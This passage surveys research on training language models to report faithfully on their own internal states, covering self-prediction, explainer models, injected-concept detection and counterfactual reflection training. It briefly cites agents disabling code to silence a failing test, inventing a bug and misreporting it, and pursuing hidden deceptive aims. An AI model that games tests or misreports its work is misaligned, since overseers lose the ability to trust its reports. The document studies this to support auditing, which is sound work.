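Atkinson and colleagues tested this by ranking the small adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switching on only the top few, and measuring the effect on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to reproduce a given share of the full adapter's effect. Even randomly chosen matrices reproduced more of the effect in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones, as expected if the two tasks share more of the adapter in the accurate reporters.

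An auditor could use this test even if they couldn't check or read the report, for instance because the model wrote it in a code. But scores varied widely among the accurate reporters, with a standard deviation of 0.26, so the test can distinguish groups of models but is unreliable for a single model. The researchers consider a high score good evidence that a report is faithful, but a low score only weak evidence that it isn't. An accurate reporter with a low score might be confabulating and happen to be right.

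Some other effect of longer training might also explain the higher similarity in the accurate group, because every accurate reporter was built on the version from step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on the version from step 1,000. Comparing characters within the earlier version avoids this problem. That version reported the preferences of some of its original 100 characters much more accurately than others. Similarity was higher for the characters it reported more accurately, but the correlation with accuracy was only about 0.2.

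The task is also much simpler than most decisions that need explaining. Each preference is a linear function with five weights, the researchers added it with an adapter, and an auditor could recover it from the model's choices without asking the model. The model states the weights without having made a choice in that conversation, so its report describes a lasting preference rather than a decision it has just made. A model that explains why it followed a professor's hint has to report what influenced a particular answer, and nobody has yet shown that the same test works in that case.

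## Training models to report on themselves accurately

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers, before researchers taught models hidden preferences and asked about them. In one example, they prompt a model to continue the text "Early in 1931, the", and it writes "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they ask the model what the second character of its output would be if given that prompt. The correct answer is "i", which the model must give without writing out any reasoning.

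Before being trained to predict their own behavior, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. After training on 30,000 examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on new sets of prompts rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. This alone doesn't show self-knowledge, because any capable system could learn the patterns of behavior in the examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. If the first model still predicts itself better, they argue, it must be using information that isn't in the examples, which would be privileged access. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When they changed a model's behavior with further training, its predictions followed the new behavior.

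They suggest that the model simulates itself by working out internally what it would write, then picking out the second character. Singh and colleagues accept that this would be privileged access but don't count it as introspection in their stricter sense, because the model would be running its ordinary computation rather than representing it. The difference may not matter to an operator who only wants to predict the model's behavior.

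A more damaging objection is that the two models differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better merely because the other had different training data or learns differently (*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, 2025). The same paper tested whether models have privileged access to their own grammatical knowledge. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's stated judgments of sentences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

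Later results are also mixed. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites work in which the self-prediction advantage was often limited to simple settings. It also cites a predictor, trained on several models' past answers, that did about as well as probes built for one model at judging whether an answer was correct. Binder and colleagues had already found that models couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as stories, and that self-prediction training didn't help with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

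*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) offers a simple explanation for some successes. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers to 500 questions. When they then asked "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training, the model often gave the right word. It couldn't have guessed the words by common sense, since they were random. But it may simply have learned to associate each question with a word, which it produces both when it answers the question and when it predicts its answer.

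### Learning explanations from interpretability tools

Predicting an answer doesn't explain how the model reached it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe internal processes, and used interpretability tools to determine the correct descriptions. They asked three kinds of question:

- What does a feature respond to? A feature here is a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of simpler directions. If a feature is most active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
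- What happens if an activation changes? The researchers replaced an activation from "Paris is the capital of" with one from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the model's answer changed and to what.
- Did part of the input matter? They added a line such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question and recorded how the answer changed when they removed it.

For the first kind of question, the explainer receives the feature's vector the same way a verbalizer receives an activation. Another model then uses the explainer's description to predict how active the feature will be on each word of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The table shows scores for descriptions of Llama-3.1-8B's features that were left out of training, and of its whole activations, which none of the explainers had trained on.

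| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B with aligned activations | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Most similar training feature's label | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The copy did better than Qwen and much better than a model nine times its size, especially on whole activations. It also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training data, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score.

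But Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same design, did almost exactly as well as the copy. The large Llama also improved a great deal when the researchers first trained a map from the target's activations to its own. Having similar activations apparently helps because the explainer doesn't have to learn to interpret unfamiliar ones. This is useful to an operator choosing an explainer, but it isn't evidence that the target has access to itself that other models lack.

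The tools can also be wrong. The copy's descriptions predicted the features' activity slightly better than the reference descriptions did, by 45.1 to 43.3. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that a judge model had scored zero, they attributed only 27% of the failures to the explainer. Training can average out random errors in the reference descriptions, but the model will learn any mistake that a tool makes consistently.

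On the second kind of question, Qwen exactly predicted the effect of changing its own activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama predicting Qwen. On Llama's activations, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. Without being given the activation, Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%. Both did better than the other model did with the activation, so reading the activation can't account for all of a model's advantage in predicting itself. Some of that advantage may come from the model's ability to predict how it would complete the sentence, as in the self-prediction test.

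When predicting how removing a hint would affect an answer, Qwen was exactly right 62.7% of the time for its own answers and 33.1% of the time for Llama's. Llama was exactly right 18.2% of the time for its own answers and 14.6% of the time for Qwen's. Li and colleagues see privileged access here too, because each model explained itself better than it explained the other. But Qwen predicted the effect on Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did. The training did correct one failure. Before training, Qwen said in only 0.4% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions on which this happened about half the time.

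### Training a model to notice an injection

Without special training, models detect injected concepts unreliably. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, trained DeepSeek-7B, a small open model, to detect them. The injection affected only the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward as it wrote. Half the training examples had an injection, and the correct answer was a sentence such as "I detect an injected thought about castle". The other half had no injection, and the correct answer was that the model detected nothing. The training used 40 words, four injection strengths and five ways of asking.

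Before training, the model named the injected word in 1 of 240 trials. After training, at the lowest injection strength, it named 17 of 20 words not used in training, such as "volcano" and "octopus". At the highest strength it named only 11, partly because it got stuck repeating itself. It raised no false alarms in 60 trials without an injection, compared with 4 before training. Fonseca Rivera gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6% for the false-alarm rate. That interval assumes the trials were independent, but trials without an injection have no concept to vary, so they may have been little more than repeats of a few familiar questions. None of them used the kind of odd prompt that makes larger models report injections that never happened.

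Fonseca Rivera argues that the trained model meets three of Lindsey's criteria: accuracy, grounding and internality. Internality is plausible because "I detect" and "I do not" differ at the second word, before the model has written anything that could reveal the concept. Fonseca Rivera doesn't claim that the model represents the state as its own, because the model may just have learned to translate an unusual vector into the most likely noun. An Activation Oracle does much the same with another model's activations. All the new words were single nouns, injected in the same way at the same layer, so the result doesn't show that the model could report a different kind of state.

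Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested for that kind of transfer. Injection made Llama 3.1 8B just as much more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they instead trained models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection. Averaged over layers and strengths, a 1-billion-parameter Llama improved from 9.6% to 60.6%, where guessing gives 10%. They then tested it on a task it had not trained on, saying which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. A version of the training that also taught the model to name the concept raised accuracy on this task from 30.2% to 52.2%. Hahami and colleagues count this as transfer, but guessing would score 50%. The trained model reached 100% at the most favorable settings, so something it learned did carry over, though not reliably.

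A model may need very little insight into its own computation to report reliably where a vector was injected. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, injected vectors into one of nine sentences and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the model's activation at the end of the prompt. In a version of OLMo 3 32B with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After brief pretraining, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time. A strong injection thus leaves a trace that is easy to detect, and training could teach a model to report that trace without helping it report anything else about its computation.

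### Training what a model would say if interrupted

In counterfactual reflection training, a developer trains a model's statements about itself in order to change its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They reasoned that if a model thinks with representations of words it could say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it thinks when uninterrupted.

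The researchers collected unfinished transcripts of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on 10,000 tasks. In one, the model had disabled part of a program to silence a failing test. At the end of each transcript, they added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model then wrote a reflection with the help of principles from the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers trained the model to produce this reflection without the principles. They did not train it on any other part of the transcript, so it never practiced behaving better in the task itself.

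They then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, an agent had failed to find a bug and had secretly created one, and the model had to continue by writing a progress report. On a scale from 0 for open admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the instructions gave the model a professional role with a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to win larger fees. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mainly because it more often refused and told the user about the aim.

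To test whether the improvement came from the words about ethics that the training had brought into the Jacobian lens, the researchers removed the lens vectors for those words from the models with and without the training:

| Test | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden aim | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

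In the first test, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement and didn't affect the untrained model. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the vectors. In the second test, removing them made both models more deceptive. The gap between the models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the training's effect in that test must have come from something else.

### When the report changes the state

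This method can help a developer make a model more honest, but it makes it harder to find out what the model was like before the training. Suppose a developer suspects that a model cares more about passing tests than about writing correct code, and trains it to say, when asked, that it is thinking about correctness. Later the model says so, and "correct" appears in the lens. The training may have changed the model's aim, or it may have added thoughts of correctness alongside the old aim. It is hard to distinguish these possibilities with the lens, because it shows words the model is ready to say, and the training made the model more ready to say "correct". Even if the report is now faithful, the developer can't learn from it whether the original suspicion was right.

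Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping the target model frozen and training only a copy to explain it. The copy's explanations then describe the original model, so strictly speaking they are not self-reports. Li and colleagues also suggest using the effect deliberately, by training a model's behavior to match explanations of how it should behave.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, measured how much explanation training changes behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using correct explanations computed from the model before training. By the end, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original's on only about 54% of questions. Adding a penalty for drift raised this to about 86%:

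L = explanation error + λ × KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

With the penalty, the explanations matched the model's current behavior better than the old behavior they had been trained to describe. When the two behaviors differed, the explanations matched the current one 79% of the time, compared with 82% in a similar experiment with moral judgments and 63% in one with refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behavior better.

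This match alone doesn't show whether the explanations followed the behavior or the behavior changed to fit the explanations. A further experiment gives better evidence because the researchers set the behavior separately. While training a model to explain its answers to ordinary questions, they also taught it answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations. It then explained its behavior on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time. A model that had learned to explain but had not learned those answers performed only at chance, so the explanations evidently followed the behavior in this experiment.

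Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one question to another and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it, which suggests that models trained with the penalty used more of the same computation to answer and to explain. Each model was trained on only one kind of cue, with explanations in a fixed format, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully predict when the effect appears.

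### What a sound training test needs

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is not enough, as Tang and colleagues found when they trained Llama-3.2-1B to report how active one of its neurons was at a particular word. The reports closely matched the neuron's natural activity. But when the researchers overwrote the neuron's value, the reports often failed to follow, especially for neurons in later layers. The model had learned to estimate the activity from other cues. They then inserted random values during training as well, and required the model to report those:

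L = w × (error on natural values) + (1 − w) × (error on inserted values) + β × (change in ordinary predictions)

where w and β set how much each part counts. This made the reports follow inserted values much better without making them less accurate on natural ones, and it helped most on unfamiliar text, such as Bengali. A test needs both kinds of value, because a model that reports only inserted ones may just be detecting that something is odd.

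The last term limits how much the training changes the rest of the model. When the researchers kept the training from changing how the model processed the text containing the word, its reports no longer followed inserted values at all. The model apparently had to process that text differently to report on it, so learning to report on a state can change that state, a problem that arises even for a single neuron.

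The test should also include kinds of state that were absent from training. Tang and colleagues' models could report a neuron's activity at new positions in a text, but not the activity of new neurons or layers. If a model trained to name "castle" can also name "volcano", that only shows that it can report new words of the same kind. A developer could train a model to report injected nouns and the influence of hints, then test whether it can report the rhyme it has planned for the end of a line. Researchers can change the plan and check whether the report changes with it.

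An outside explainer should have the same training data as the model it explains and resemble that model as closely as possible. Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the behavior and explanations of the model they had already trained. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the model itself. Both started from the same weights, so the model's lead over the copy is harder to attribute to a difference between model families than Llama's lead over GPT-4o.

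The reward must depend on the measured state, not on how good the report sounds. A grader who reads only the transcript would approve of the story about carrying the 1, since it is clear and leads to 95. Training with that grader would teach the model to confabulate more convincingly. Unwelcome answers, such as "the hint changed my answer", should also be correct about as often as welcome ones. Guo and colleagues warn that if one answer is nearly always right, the model learns to repeat it instead of examining its own behavior. Counterfactual reflection training doesn't tie the reward to the measured state. It rewards the model for voicing good principles whether or not they guided what it did.

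Finally, the developer should keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare the reports with the internal states of both versions. If the reports match only the trained version's states, the developer will have to examine the earlier version by other means.
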